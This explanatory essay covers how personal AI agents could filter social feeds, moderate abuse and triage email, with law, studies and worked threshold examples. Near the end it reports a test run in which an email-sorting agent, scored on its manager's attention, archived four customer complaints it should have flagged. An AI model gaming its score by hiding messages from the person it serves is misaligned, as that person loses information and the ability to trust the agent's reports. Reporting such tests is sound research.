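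The suit relied on Section 230, the American law best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post. Section 230(c)(2)(B) also protects those who give people the technical means to restrict access to material they find objectionable. Platforms usually invoke Section 230 to defend their own moderation, but Zuckerman argued that it also protects a tool that lets users remove what they personally object to. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and other organisations supported this reading in their *Amici Brief in Support of Plaintiff Ethan Zuckerman* (2024), arguing that Congress had meant to protect tools that give users control.

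In November 2024 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley dismissed the case without deciding the point, but left Zuckerman free to refile. According to Legal Reader, Meta had called the suit "baseless" and the extension hypothetical. Zuckerman's lawyers thought the judge wanted the tool coded first, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides With Meta In Fight Over Research Tool*. The institute now lists the case as concluded. A developer who wants to know whether such a tool is legal must therefore build it first and risk a dispute with Meta, which will deter most hobbyists.

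### What the statutes give users

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users choices about a platform's own feed. Platforms must explain the main factors in their recommendations and any options for changing them. The largest must also offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. The Amsterdam ruling against Facebook and Instagram concerned this kind of choice. The Act doesn't require a platform to accept somebody else's ranking, but it could still help an agent, because a feed not tailored to Marta's clicks may be better for the agent to sort.

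California's SB 976 bars companies from giving minors feeds that the law classes as addictive. It doesn't open feeds to outside filters either. In August 2026 a court weakened the companies' claim that such features are protected speech, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that supported the state.

Portability laws come closer, but they mostly cover the user's own data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people obtain the personal data they have provided, in a machine-readable format, and send it to another company. The company normally has a month to respond, which is far too slow for a daily feed. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) goes further for services the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They must give users, and third parties they authorise, free and continuous access to data the user provided or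 generated. An agent could use this to keep an up-to-date record of Marta's likes and follows. But a post her supplier wrote is not obviously her data, even if it appeared in her feed.

The DMA also requires WhatsApp and Messenger to exchange messages with rival services that request it, while preserving end-to-end encryption. A rival app could filter and sort the messages it receives, but this duty doesn't let Marta attach a filter to WhatsApp itself.

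The *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025) requires social media companies to connect with other services through an open protocol. Its main duties apply from 1 July 2026. With a user's permission, a third party can obtain what that user has posted and receive notice of anything new. Companies may charge a reasonable fee for heavy use and can be fined up to $2,500 per violation. The Act excludes email and other people's private posts, and it doesn't require companies to reveal their ranking systems.

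In Utah, therefore, a curation agent working for a reader mainly needs permission from the people who write the posts. If Marta's sister lived there, she could authorise Marta's agent to collect her own posts. The wholesaler couldn't do the same, because the Act defines a user as an individual. Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026) give authors more control from July 2027 by requiring other users' consent before their comments can be shared along with someone else's data. They also require data sharing in real time, which would make it more useful for a feed.

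None of these laws gives Marta a general right to use software of her choice to read and reorder her feed. Wang, Lin and colleagues add that platforms have the incentive and the resources to comply only minimally with their existing duties.

### The platforms' case and the users' case

Security is the platforms' most persuasive general argument, because an agent that can act in an account can do damage there. Amazon (2025) complained in its letter to Perplexity that Perplexity's terms claimed broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. Perplexity replied that login details stay on the user's own device, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Both could be true, since a company can reserve rights it doesn't use. Amazon argued in its request for a rehearing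 that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

Platforms also worry about scraping, the automated copying of material in bulk. If 10,000 people used an agent that sent 400 posts a day per user to its maker, the maker would receive four million posts a day, counting repeats. To the platform, this can look much like 10,000 private filters that keep nothing. Agents may also put other users' privacy and the platform's advertising revenue at risk.

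Users reply that they may already read the page, so they should be able to have software read it for them. Blind people have long used screen readers. EFF made a related argument in the Amazon case, that users, not Perplexity, operate the assistant. Amazon is also an imperfect judge of which shopping agents are safe, because it makes its own. Goldman accepts that website owners need some power to fend off attacks but expects them to claim more than they need.

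Requiring agents to identify themselves would let a platform slow down or investigate a misbehaving one, but it would also let the platform block every agent that competes with it. The requirement would be fair to users only if the platform also had to admit agents that met published safety conditions, and American law currently imposes no such general duty.

Suppose Marta's agent only hides adverts on her own laptop. It sends no data anywhere and exposes none of her friends, so only the objection about revenue applies, though it is a serious one. Suppose a platform earns an average of $60 a year per user from adverts and spends $40. If a tenth of users hide every advert, the average falls to $54 and the platform still makes money. If four in ten do so, it falls to $36 and the platform loses money. The platform could reasonably charge those users or refuse to serve them, but that doesn't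 make the filter a security threat. German courts have treated ad blocking as a matter of business and copyright. The Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that offering an ad blocker was not unfair competition, but in 2025 it sent a publisher's copyright claim back to a lower court.

Suppose the agent copies the photos that Marta's sister shares only with friends and stores them on its maker's servers. Marta's right to look at the photos doesn't settle whether a company may keep them. The platform has a strong objection here, even if it also has commercial motives.

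The Ninth Circuit's test doesn't separate these cases well because it depends on which computer contacts the platform rather than where the sister's photos go afterwards, which is what matters for her privacy. Comet passed the test while sending screenshots to Perplexity's servers, because those servers never contacted Amazon's. An agent that sent screenshots of the sister's photos to its maker could pass too. But a remote service that signed in to Marta's account, read only public posts and deleted them at once might fail.

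## Hiding abuse and unwanted posts for one person

If Marta's agent can access the posts Marta sees, hiding some of them is one of the simplest things it can do. Personal moderation means hiding content only from the user who chooses to hide it. Suppose Marta complains publicly about a wholesaler's prices and a stranger replies with an insult. If her filter hides the reply, everyone else can still read it, whereas nobody could if the platform removed it.

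Blocking applies to a person rather than a single comment. It usually stops the stranger from seeing or answering Marta's posts, and the stranger can usually tell. Muting hides the stranger's posts from Marta but still lets the stranger see and answer hers. Ranking the reply lower, which researchers have also tried as a way to reduce political hostility, makes Marta less likely to see it, but she still might. Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, point out that people trying to avoid harm may want more certainty. They also cite a survey of 983 American adults in which a narrow majority (52.4%) preferred a personal setting to platform-wide moderation for hate speech, though a platform can offer both.

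### From a score to a hidden post

Many filters rely on a classifier. A widely used one, Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, gives each post a toxicity score from 0 to 1. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) describe this score as the predicted share of human annotators who would call the post toxic. "Toxic" here means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave a discussion. The user or the designer sets a threshold, and the software hides, blurs or labels every post that scores above it.

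The score estimates the share of annotators who would object to a post, not how severe the post is. A score of 0.4 means that four annotators in ten are predicted to object.

Suppose Marta's complaint draws 200 comments, 20 of which she would consider abusive. The table shows what might happen at three thresholds, using invented numbers.

| Threshold | Abusive comments hidden | Abusive comments shown | Harmless comments hidden |
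|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.33 | 18 | 2 | 22 |

Lowering the threshold raises the filter's recall, the share of abuse it catches, from 40% to 90%. But its precision, the share of hidden comments that are abusive, falls from 89% to 45%. At a threshold of 0.33, the filter would hide more harmless comments than abusive ones from Marta, perhaps including one from a pharmacist swearing about the same shortage. The best setting depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be for her, as it does when an agent sorts email.

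A milder response does less harm when the software makes a mistake. If it blurs the pharmacist's comment, Marta can reveal it with one click. In *Take the Power Back*, Luther, Heuer and colleagues (2026) asked 40 activists in Germany who had experienced hate speech to design an imaginary filter for Instagram. For comments, the activists' top priority was choosing whether the filter should remove hate speech, blur it, put it behind a warning or move it to a "review later" folder. Being able to check and reverse the filter's decisions came third.

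### Word lists and sliders

Jhaver and colleagues had 24 social media users try several filters on an imitation feed of 30 comments. Participants easily understood the word filter but disliked that it ignored context, an old weakness of mute lists. An Australian noted that one word many people find obscene is often harmless in Australia. Others thought listing every offensive word and its misspellings would take a lot of work. One was uncomfortable having to type a racial slur to block it.

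Toxicity sliders save users from typing, but participants couldn't tell what "toxicity" covered or why one insult counted as worse than another. *Ignorance is not Bliss* (Heung, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar reaction from 23 disabled social media users who were shown filter designs. One participant said that rating prejudice from mild to severe was like asking whether someone had been punched only mildly. Most preferred separate switches for types of abuse, such as accusations of faking a disability. Some found patronizing remarks more draining than slurs, so a filter that allowed "mild" comments would have shown them the ones they most wanted to avoid.

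Neither study followed people using these filters on their own feeds, so the results are better evidence of what confuses or offends people than of which controls they would keep using.

### Why one threshold cannot suit everybody

People often disagree about what a filter should hide. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, each participant marked 100 YouTube comments on political topics to keep or remove. On half of the comments, at least a quarter of those who judged the comment disagreed with the majority, so any single rule would have gone against at least that many people.

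Some of this disagreement depends on who is speaking. Disabled people, for example, may use a word among themselves that they would find insulting from anyone else. It can also come from personal history. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2025), in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, interviewed a woman who was devastated by a friend's pregnancy announcement soon after her miscarriage. Another participant was recovering from binge eating and wanted the food removed from photos of friends. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help a platform here, because no single decision about these posts is right for everyone.

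This is a good argument for personal settings when the harm comes from seeing a post, but a much weaker one when it comes from other people seeing it. If somebody publishes Marta's address or spreads a false rumour that she takes bribes, hiding the post from her does not undo the damage. Some of Heung and colleagues' participants objected that personal filters would leave abuse visible to others and impose no consequences on harassers. All of Jhaver and colleagues' participants thought platforms should remove calls to violence for everyone.

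### Labels that anyone can publish

Bluesky separates judging a post from deciding what to do about it. A labelling service reads public posts and attaches labels such as "rude" or "spam". Each user can choose whether a label hides a post, puts a warning over it or appears beside it. Users can also subscribe to labelling services run by other people. When Bluesky (2024) announced this "stackable" approach, it released the code of Ozone, a tool that lets teams review and label posts together.

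A label can be very specific. The example in AT Protocol's *Creating a Labeler* is a "Spider Warning", which covers the picture but not the text and shows a warning by default. A label can also apply to an entire account, in which case the warning appears on all of its posts, according to Bluesky's *Labels and moderation*. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) found volunteers labelling AI-made images, screenshots and pictures without a text description. It suggested that volunteer services might end up handling niche subjects while Bluesky did most of the ordinary moderation.

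Bluesky's own moderation service, which every user gets by default, labels posts sparingly and often slowly. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 10.7 million labels that the service put on posts in 2025. More than nine in ten marked pornography, other sexual content or nudity. The researchers agreed with 83.7% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 labelled posts. But when they read 1,000 random posts, they found 4.5 times as many harmful ones as the service had labelled, a recall of only 22%. The researchers judged the posts themselves, and others might have judged differently.

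The median delay was 7.1 seconds for the label "porn" and 8.4 days for "rude". Singh and colleagues think the longer delay is a sign of human review. Human reviewers may understand context better, but Marta will probably have read an insult long before the label arrives. An agent that judges replies as they come in could protect her sooner.

Bluesky runs labeling services for five countries, including Germany and Brazil, to comply with local law. People connecting from those countries can't change the settings for these labels, so when one of them hides a post, that is platform moderation.

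### Filters in the user's own words

A language model can filter by a preference that no labelling service has anticipated. In the experiment with YouTube comments, filters written as instructions to a language model performed best because they caught more of the unwanted comments. Their recall was 23 percentage points higher than that of word rules and 21 points higher than that of filters trained on examples, and their precision was about the same as that of the rules. These filters came close to their best performance within about five minutes, but participants struggled to refine them after that. One participant couldn't get the model to distinguish calling someone a fool from a more serious attack.

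Zhang and colleagues use a language model to turn a user's complaint into a narrower rule. They give the model "Block anime" as an example of a rule that is too broad, and suggest blocking only anime posts that are obviously sexual or vulgar. A user who wanted to avoid all anime would need to see the narrower rule and correct it. The model also gives each rule a strength, which works much like a threshold. The strongest setting hides any post that is even slightly relevant, while a moderate one hides only posts that clearly belong to the subject.

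*Promptimizer* (2025) observes that people refine a filter once they see its mistakes. They don't notice posts it wrongly hides, so their corrections will tend to make it stricter unless it shows them a sample of what it hid.

A filter can also change part of a post and leave the rest. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh built DIY-MOD, a browser extension that can blur the food in a photo, paint over it or redraw it in an impressionist style. The extension can also rewrite text, and it marks every post it alters. In two small studies, participants felt safer and more in control, and could take part in communities they had avoided.

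By contrast, most of Heung and colleagues' participants disliked the idea of an AI system rewording insults. They found it patronizing, and some wanted the exact words so they could report them. The two results are compatible because a picture of a friend's dinner isn't aimed at the viewer and little is lost by blurring it, whereas softening an insult misleads the target about what somebody said.

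### An experiment with concealed filtering

In a six-week experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, hiding hostile posts made people feel worse.

The team recruited American adults who used social media on desktop computers and had them install a browser extension for Facebook, X and Reddit. For a randomly assigned 60% of them, the extension hid posts and comments with a toxicity score above 0.33. For half of this group, it also hid posts that treated opponents as inferior or less than human. The remaining 40% formed two control groups. In one the extension hid nothing, and in the other it hid random posts at about the same rate. The experiment ran during the 2024 election campaign and again in the summer of 2025. Of the 1,394 people who enrolled, 664 used the extension and completed the survey at six weeks, and dropout did not differ between the groups.

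The filter removed almost all toxic material, which made up 7.75% of what the control groups saw and 0.05% of what the filtered group saw. But symptoms of anxiety and depression rose in the filtered group by 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) relative to the controls. That is 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and 1.0 point on a 27-point depression scale.

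These changes are small for each person, but they moved many people past a clinical cutoff. Before the experiment, 31% had at least moderate symptoms on one of the two scales, and filtering raised that share by 12.1 percentage points. The overall effect was about a third as large as the improvement from four weeks with a mindfulness app in another trial. The effect was still present at twelve weeks, though the estimate was less precise.

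Hiding random posts had no detectable effect, so the harm came from losing the toxic posts in particular, not simply from having a shorter or disrupted feed.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the main reason is social connection. Readers can also learn from a hostile post what their friends are arguing about, or that somebody else is angry about the same thing. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations in the filtered group, the largest change among the possible explanations the team tested. The team added the loneliness question late, so that figure comes only from the second round. When they included later answers from the first round, the estimate fell to 0.21.

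Other results fit this explanation. The harm was greater among people whose feeds contained more posts by ordinary acquaintances and fewer by public figures or organisations. It was 0.17 standard deviations for people who mostly used Facebook and 0.21 for those who mostly used X, but only 0.01 for those who mostly used Reddit, where people gather around topics more than friendships. On Facebook, 48% of the toxic political posts favoured the reader's own side, 11% favoured the other and the rest were unclear, so the filter was often hiding posts by the reader's political allies. But the team didn't assign people to platforms or friends, so these comparisons may reflect other differences between the users.

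The team also suggests that other people's bad behaviour lets users feel good about themselves by comparison. The evidence is weak, because the result did not hold up once the team corrected for the number of outcomes it tested.

The experiment is strong evidence against one kind of filtering, but it did not test personal moderation as defined here. Participants didn't choose the filter or set its threshold, and the recruiters didn't tell them what the extension did. When the extension hid a post, the posts below moved up to fill the gap. The only visible trace was on Facebook, where the words "Deleted comment" replaced a hidden comment. People in the filtered group were no more likely than the others to report that their social media experience had changed.

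Somebody who asks for a filter might feel relieved, and would know why their feed had gone quiet. But they still wouldn't see a friend's hidden post, so the loneliness might remain. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger. It also didn't look separately at people who receive a lot of abuse, who have the most to gain from a filter.

At a threshold of 0.33, the filter could hide a post that two-thirds of annotators would not have called toxic. A threshold of 0.8 would leave many more arguments between friends in the feed and might do less harm.

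Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues measured the effect only on readers, not on the targets of abuse or on violence offline, so they don't conclude that platforms should stop moderating. They suggest putting a warning or a "view anyway" button on toxic posts, letting users set their own thresholds, and filtering posts by friends more lightly than posts by public figures. The experiment didn't test any of these. A warning would still let people read a friend's post, but it may not spare them much abuse. Most of Heung and colleagues' participants admitted that they would be tempted to look, and one guessed that she would look about 80% of the time.

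### When the hidden post matters

Suppose Marta rejects a supplier's bid and the owner's friends send her 300 insults in a weekend. Mixed in with them is a polite message from a stranger who says he knows which door she leaves by and will be waiting there on Monday. She has good reason to hide the insults, but she needs to know about the threat. A participant who had received rape threats told Jhaver and colleagues that she wanted to keep seeing such messages because they could warn her of an attack offline. For the same reason, Tune, an experimental Google extension that filtered comments by toxicity, carried a notice that it was not meant for direct targets of harassment.

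Marta's agent should check for threats, stalking and personal details such as her address separately from toxicity, because a toxicity threshold measures rudeness and the most dangerous message may be the most polite. Heung and colleagues recommend notifying users of physical threats instead of removing them from view. The agent could tell Marta that one message mentions her workplace, keep the original as evidence, and let her open it or send it to a colleague or the police. Because the agent may miss a threat, it should also keep the other 299 messages, and somebody she trusts could read them for her.

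In the other case, a friend of Marta's writes late one night that everyone he knows is a useless bastard and that he can't go on like this. The post is abusive, and the insult may include Marta, but it is also a call for help. A filter she set up against strangers would hide it because of the swearing. One participant in Jhaver and colleagues' study wanted to see angry posts, even offensive ones, in case she could help.

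A language model might recognise the friend's distress, but Marta shouldn't have to depend on that. A safer rule is to exempt people she names from the toxicity filter, as several of Heung and colleagues' participants suggested. She should list them herself, because the agent can't safely infer them from whom she follows or how often she writes to them. Someone harassed by a former partner or a relative may need the filter for the people she has written to most.

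## Sorting email, messages, calendars and podcasts

Triage means sorting incoming items by how soon, if at all, they need the user's attention. It differs from feed ranking mainly because the items are addressed to the user. Many of the people who email Marta are owed a reply. The sender of an email or a meeting invitation often expects an answer and may take silence as a refusal, whereas nobody is waiting for her to read a particular post in her feed. Overlooking one deadline can harm her more than a month of good sorting helps. But a sender who hears nothing may write again or phone, which reveals some mistakes that would go unnoticed in a feed.

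### How unlikely an item must be before the agent hides it

Besides missing important items, a filter can raise false alarms by showing unimportant ones. Let a miss cost m and a false alarm cost c, and let p be the probability that an email matters. Hiding the email costs p × m on average, and showing it costs (1 − p) × c. The agent should therefore show it when

p × m > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c / (c + m)

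If missing an email Marta needs is 50 times as bad as reading one she doesn't, the agent should show her any email with more than a 1 in 51 chance (about 2%) of being one she needs. It should therefore show her an email even if it estimates a 97% chance that she doesn't need it.

The threshold depends on what is at stake, so a good agent would not use the same one for everything. With invented costs for Marta, and a needless read still costing 1:

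| Item | Cost of a miss | Show if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Possible shortage notice | 500 | 0.2% |
| Possible deadline from a supplier | 50 | 2% |
| Invitation to an optional briefing | 5 | 17% |
| Newsletter | 1 | 50% |

Suppose that 6 of Marta's 120 daily emails are important, and that her filter catches 95% of these and wrongly passes 10% of the other 114. On an average day, it shows her 5.7 important emails and 11.4 unimportant ones, about 17 in all. It hides 0.3 important ones a day, or about two a week.

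Without the filter she would read all 114 unimportant emails. The filter saves her 102.6 needless reads a day but causes 0.3 misses, which is 342 reads saved per miss. It is worth using unless a miss is worse for her than about 342 needless reads, which would take nearly three hours at thirty seconds each.

Most missed emails cost less than that, but a missed shortage notice could cost a hospital buyer far more. She could keep the filter but exempt her wholesalers. She could also skim the subject lines of the 103 hidden emails, which would take three and a half minutes at two seconds each. Even if the filter is better than none, it might be hiding a few emails with a 10% chance of mattering, which she would have seen under the 2% rule.

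### When to act, ask or stay silent

The threshold is a special case of a rule that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Horvitz assigned a value to each of the four combinations of whether the software acts and whether the user wants it to. Acting has the higher expected value when the probability that the user wants the action is above a certain level.

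Horvitz then added a third option, asking the user. A question bothers the user less than an unwanted action, but helps less than doing what the user wanted. This usually produces two probability thresholds. The agent does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one. Suppose Marta's agent finds what may be an appointment in an email. Rate the harm of failing to add a real appointment at 10, of adding a false one at 20, and of asking at 1, whether or not the appointment is real. The agent should then ask if the probability that the appointment is real is between 10% and 95%, and add it without asking if the probability is higher.

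Horvitz tested the idea in LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook mail program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something, using a classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct. Users could set the probability thresholds for asking and for acting. If LookOut couldn't work out the day and time, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. It also waited longer before offering help with a long message, to give the user time to read it.

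Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel covered timing more fully in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, written the same year. They treated an email's urgency as the amount lost with each hour of delay. An alert is worth sending when waiting until the user next checks the inbox would do more harm than interrupting them.

Suppose a supplier's question does Marta 2 units of harm for every hour it waits, and she will check her inbox in three hours anyway. Alerting her now would prevent 6 units of harm. If she is in a meeting and an interruption would do 10 units of harm, the agent should wait. If a second email arrives for which an alert would prevent 7 units, and one combined alert would do 11, the agent should interrupt her, because the combined alert would prevent 13. According to the paper, adding the benefits in this way can overstate the total when the messages are about the same thing.

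### What Gmail learned from clicks

Google brought a version of triage to ordinary users in August 2010, when Aberdeen announced Priority Inbox in *Email overload?*. *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, by Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, explains how the system predicted the probability that a user would act on a message within a set time, for example by opening or answering it. The predictions were based partly on how much of a sender's mail the user normally read, recent words in the subject line, and whether the user had started the conversation.

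Each message received a score from a model of all users, plus a correction from a model of the individual:

s = shared score + personal score, and p = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

If most people ignore one type of supplier bulletin, its shared score might be −1, giving a probability of 27%. If Marta always opens these bulletins, a personal score of +2 would raise the total to 1 and the probability to 73%.

The team also gave each user a separate threshold. People disagreed about how bad a miss was compared with a false alarm, and the system couldn't infer their views from their behaviour, so it moved the threshold when a user repeatedly corrected it in the same direction. On 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand, the shared model alone was wrong 45% of the time. Adding personal models reduced this to 38%, and adding personal thresholds as well reduced it to 31%. These rates are high partly because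 people mostly mark a message when the system is wrong. On ordinary mail, the system agreed with users' behaviour about 80% of the time.

The system's miss rate was three to four times its false alarm rate, whereas one would expect the reverse if a miss were 50 times as bad as a false alarm. But the system counted a message as important if the user opened it, and people open plenty of mail that they admit is merely interesting, so many of the "misses" were correct from the user's point of view. Messages it didn't mark as important also stayed in the inbox, so a real miss did less harm than it would with a filter that hides mail.

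Among Google employees who received similar amounts of mail, about 2,000 users of Priority Inbox spent 6% less time reading it than non-users did. Google's *A Priority Inbox update* (Takacsi-Nagy, 2010) reported 15% less for typical users, but it compared people who chose the feature with people who didn't, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### What the mail services offer now

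Gmail's current equivalent is AI Inbox, a separate view that lists suggested tasks and "topics to catch up on". According to Google's January 2026 announcement, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, it identifies the people who matter to the user from frequent correspondence, the user's contacts and relationships it infers from their messages. Mehta reported in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* (2026) that by October Google was extending it to paying organisations, but only in English in the United States, and that personal accounts still needed a paid plan.

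AI Inbox processes only mail in Gmail's "Primary" tab and doesn't support attachments or encrypted mail, according to Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox*. If Gmail files a wholesaler's notice under "Promotions", AI Inbox never processes it, however capable its language model is. The screening step in a feed has the same weakness.

Android Authority's *I thought I’d hate Gmail’s new AI Inbox, but it’s surprisingly great* (2026) gives a mixed account of the feature after a few weeks of use. AI Inbox picked out a warning about unauthorised parking from an email with the subject "A new post has been added to the wall", which the reviewer would probably have ignored. The warning would also have been hard to catch with a keyword rule based on the subject line. But on some days the lists were nearly empty, and when the reviewer and a partner received the same email, AI Inbox sometimes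 highlighted it for only one of them. The reviewer recommended treating it as a safety net, and wanted a way to specify which emails it should always or never show. Without that control, AI Inbox is closer to a platform's recommender than to a curation agent, because it mostly infers what matters instead of following instructions.

Outlook's Prioritize My Inbox feature came closer. It marked each arriving email as high, normal or low priority and gave a reason, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Outlook*. Users could write their own priority instructions. Microsoft began removing the feature on 26 October 2026, with no way to opt out, and Office Watch's *Outlook's Prioritize My Inbox Is Going Away* (2026) advised readers to save their instructions before it disappeared. Marta's rules for her mail would be safer in her own file, which she could give to another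 agent.

Microsoft has moved toward tools that brief users and carry out their instructions. In November it previewed Today, which uses email, calendar and chats to list the user's priorities (Touil, 2026, *Microsoft Today*). Users can also tell Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in ordinary language to flag, archive or delete messages or to create inbox rules, according to Microsoft's triage guide.

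*Email Marketing in the AI Inbox* (Digital Matters, 2026) reports that Apple Mail has "Priority Messages" and AI-written previews, and that Yahoo also summarises messages. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Pulse, a daily briefing that could use a connected mail account and calendar. General agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse may do sorting as one of many tasks.

### Invitations and episodes

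An invitation is harder to triage than an email of the same length because its importance depends on what else is in the calendar. A routine supplier call matters less on a day when Marta is also due to meet the regulator. Copilot can review the coming days and suggest which meetings to decline, follow without attending, delegate or replace with written updates, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft turns Copilot in Outlook into an agent*. It can also reschedule meetings that clash, as Mitchell reported in *Microsoft adds agentic Copilot tools to Outlook inbox* (2026). Suggesting changes is a safer default than making them, because the organiser sees a refusal at once and the invitation may not mention that Marta's manager particularly wants her to attend.

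Missing a podcast episode does little harm, because nobody expects an answer and the episode will usually still be available next month. A false alarm, however, can waste much more time than a needless email. Suppose Marta gives an episode five minutes before abandoning it, and missing a good one is as bad for her as wasting twenty minutes. The rule then gives a threshold of 5/25, or 20%, ten times the one for her email. If the agent used the 2% threshold for both, it would recommend far too many episodes.

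The agent needs a transcript to judge an episode properly, because a title and short description cover little of an hour's talk. At 150 words a minute, Marta's ten forty-minute episodes come to 60,000 words, which a model could read in a little over three minutes at 300 words a second. Apple's podcast app has produced automatic transcripts since 2024, and the podcast app Snipd also generates chapters and summaries. Transcription introduces mistakes, such as misheard names of medicines. If a summary links each point to a moment in the recording, listeners can check it against the audio or play only the ten minutes on drug pricing, though this is less useful to people who listen for company.

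### Tests of language models on email

*Measure Before You Train* (Lucca, 2026) tested eleven systems on 231 real emails in Italian and English from one person's inbox. The inbox already had an AI agent, and Lucca first checked the labels it had been displaying. They gave the right type of message, such as "request" or "newsletter", for only 28% of the emails. Labelling every email with the most common type would have been right for 57%. Nobody had noticed, because the agent's only record of each email's type was its own labels.

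A simple statistical classifier trained on about 200 hand-labelled emails had the highest accuracy on every question, though its lead over the best language models could be due to chance. The ranking changed when Lucca looked at what each system would do with the emails. Of the 68 emails that needed a reply or a task, the classifier would have ignored 12 (18%), while Gemma 4 26B, a freely available language model from Google, would have ignored 3 (4%). But 19 of the 24 tasks that Gemma created were useless, and it left far more junk in the inbox.

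Lucca combined these errors into a single cost:

cost = price of a miss × misses + useless tasks + ½ × needless drafts + junk left in the inbox

The table applies this formula at two prices. The middle row is the same classifier with a stricter threshold for ignoring an email.

| System | Misses | Useless tasks | Needless drafts | Junk left | Cost if a miss costs 5 | Cost if a miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
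| Classifier | 12 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 69.5 | 609.5 |
| Classifier, stricter threshold | 7 | 3 | 7 | 33 | 74.5 | 389.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 3 | 19 | 21 | 40 | 84.5 | 219.5 |

The simple classifier is best for someone who can tolerate missing things, while the language model is best for someone in Marta's position. But the evidence is thin, because Gemma's advantage comes from nine emails. At a penalty of 10, the differences in total penalty among the leading systems were not statistically significant.

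The stricter threshold reduced the classifier's misses from 18% to 10% without any new training, but users of commercial tools rarely see this setting. Gemma, as Lucca ran it, returned an answer without a probability, so there was no threshold to adjust. Even when a model gives a probability, it can't always be used directly. The classifier was right about the type of message 79% of the time, while its average confidence was only 32%. Applying the 2% rule directly to numbers like these would put the cutoff in the wrong place, so it's safer to choose one by trying several on emails the user has already labelled.

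Horvitz's middle option also helped. The classifier sometimes judged that an email was junk but also that it needed a reply or a task. By asking the owner about these emails instead of ignoring them, the system recovered 3 of the 12 misses with five questions.

Triage depends partly on information that isn't in the email. Two people relabelled 60 of the messages without seeing the reference answers. Their labels for the type of message agreed with the reference at 0.81 and 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but their labels for whether the email needed a reply scored only 0.15 and 0.05. An outsider can recognise a request but may not know whether the owner has already dealt with it by phone. Gemma predicted the sender's relationship to the owner correctly 60% of the time from the text, while copying the relationship from another email by the same sender was right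 98.6% of the time. Copying works only for known senders, who sent 63% of the emails in this sample, and Lucca suggests that the agent should ask about new ones.

In *Argo*, Ray, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2026) found that models such as GPT-4.1 label email by importance well but cost too much to run on all of a large company's mail. Their system searches for cheaper ways to label it, and on three public email collections it cut the cost by a factor of 148 to 167 with almost no loss of quality.

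Multi-step work is much harder. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language model configurations on 206 office tasks in an artificial mailbox, such as finding information across messages and coordinating several steps. The best configuration passed only 33.5% of the tasks, although 99.7% of its commands to the mail system ran without an error. The models could operate the software but often did the wrong thing with it, so a user has little reason to assume the work is right just because every command succeeded.

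An agent can also sort badly because someone gave it the wrong goal. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports a run in which an agent sorted mail for a fictional product manager, who wanted to see everything from customers and anything urgent. The agent also learned that its performance score was the share of the manager's attention spent on core work, and that messages about billing complaints lowered the score. It archived all four messages that it should have forwarded or flagged as urgent. This was a single run in a scenario built to create temptation, so it doesn't show how often agents do this. In terms of the threshold rule, the score penalized every interruption but no missed messages, so the agent could score best by hiding everything that counted against it.

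### When the summary is wrong

An agent can select the right email and still summarize it wrongly. Suppose the filter shows Marta her 5.7 important emails a day as summaries, and 3% of the summaries contain a serious mistake. That adds about 1.2 errors a week to her two misses. Showing her more emails won't reduce these errors, and she is less likely to discover them than the misses, because once she has read a summary, the email seems dealt with. If a supplier writes that a delivery will come on Friday unless customs holds it, and the agent shortens this to "Delivery on Friday", she has no reason to open the original.

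Apple's notification summaries, the best-known case, condensed a phone's alerts, sometimes merging several from one app into a single line. In December 2024, soon after the feature's wider release, some iPhone users received a false summary saying that Luigi Mangione, who was in prison charged with murdering a health insurance executive, had shot himself. The summary appeared to come from the BBC, which complained to Apple. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, called on Apple to switch the feature off, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024).

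Other errors followed the same pattern. Willison (2024) noted that a New York Times headline about an international arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister became "Netanyahu arrested". In January the feature reported that the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship before he had played the final. On the same day it garbled a story about a Brazilian tennis player and reported that Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, according to MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* (2025). In most of these cases the summary presented something possible or related as something that had happened. A headline leaves little room for the qualifiers that prevent this, and Willison understood that Apple was using a fairly small model that ran on the phone.

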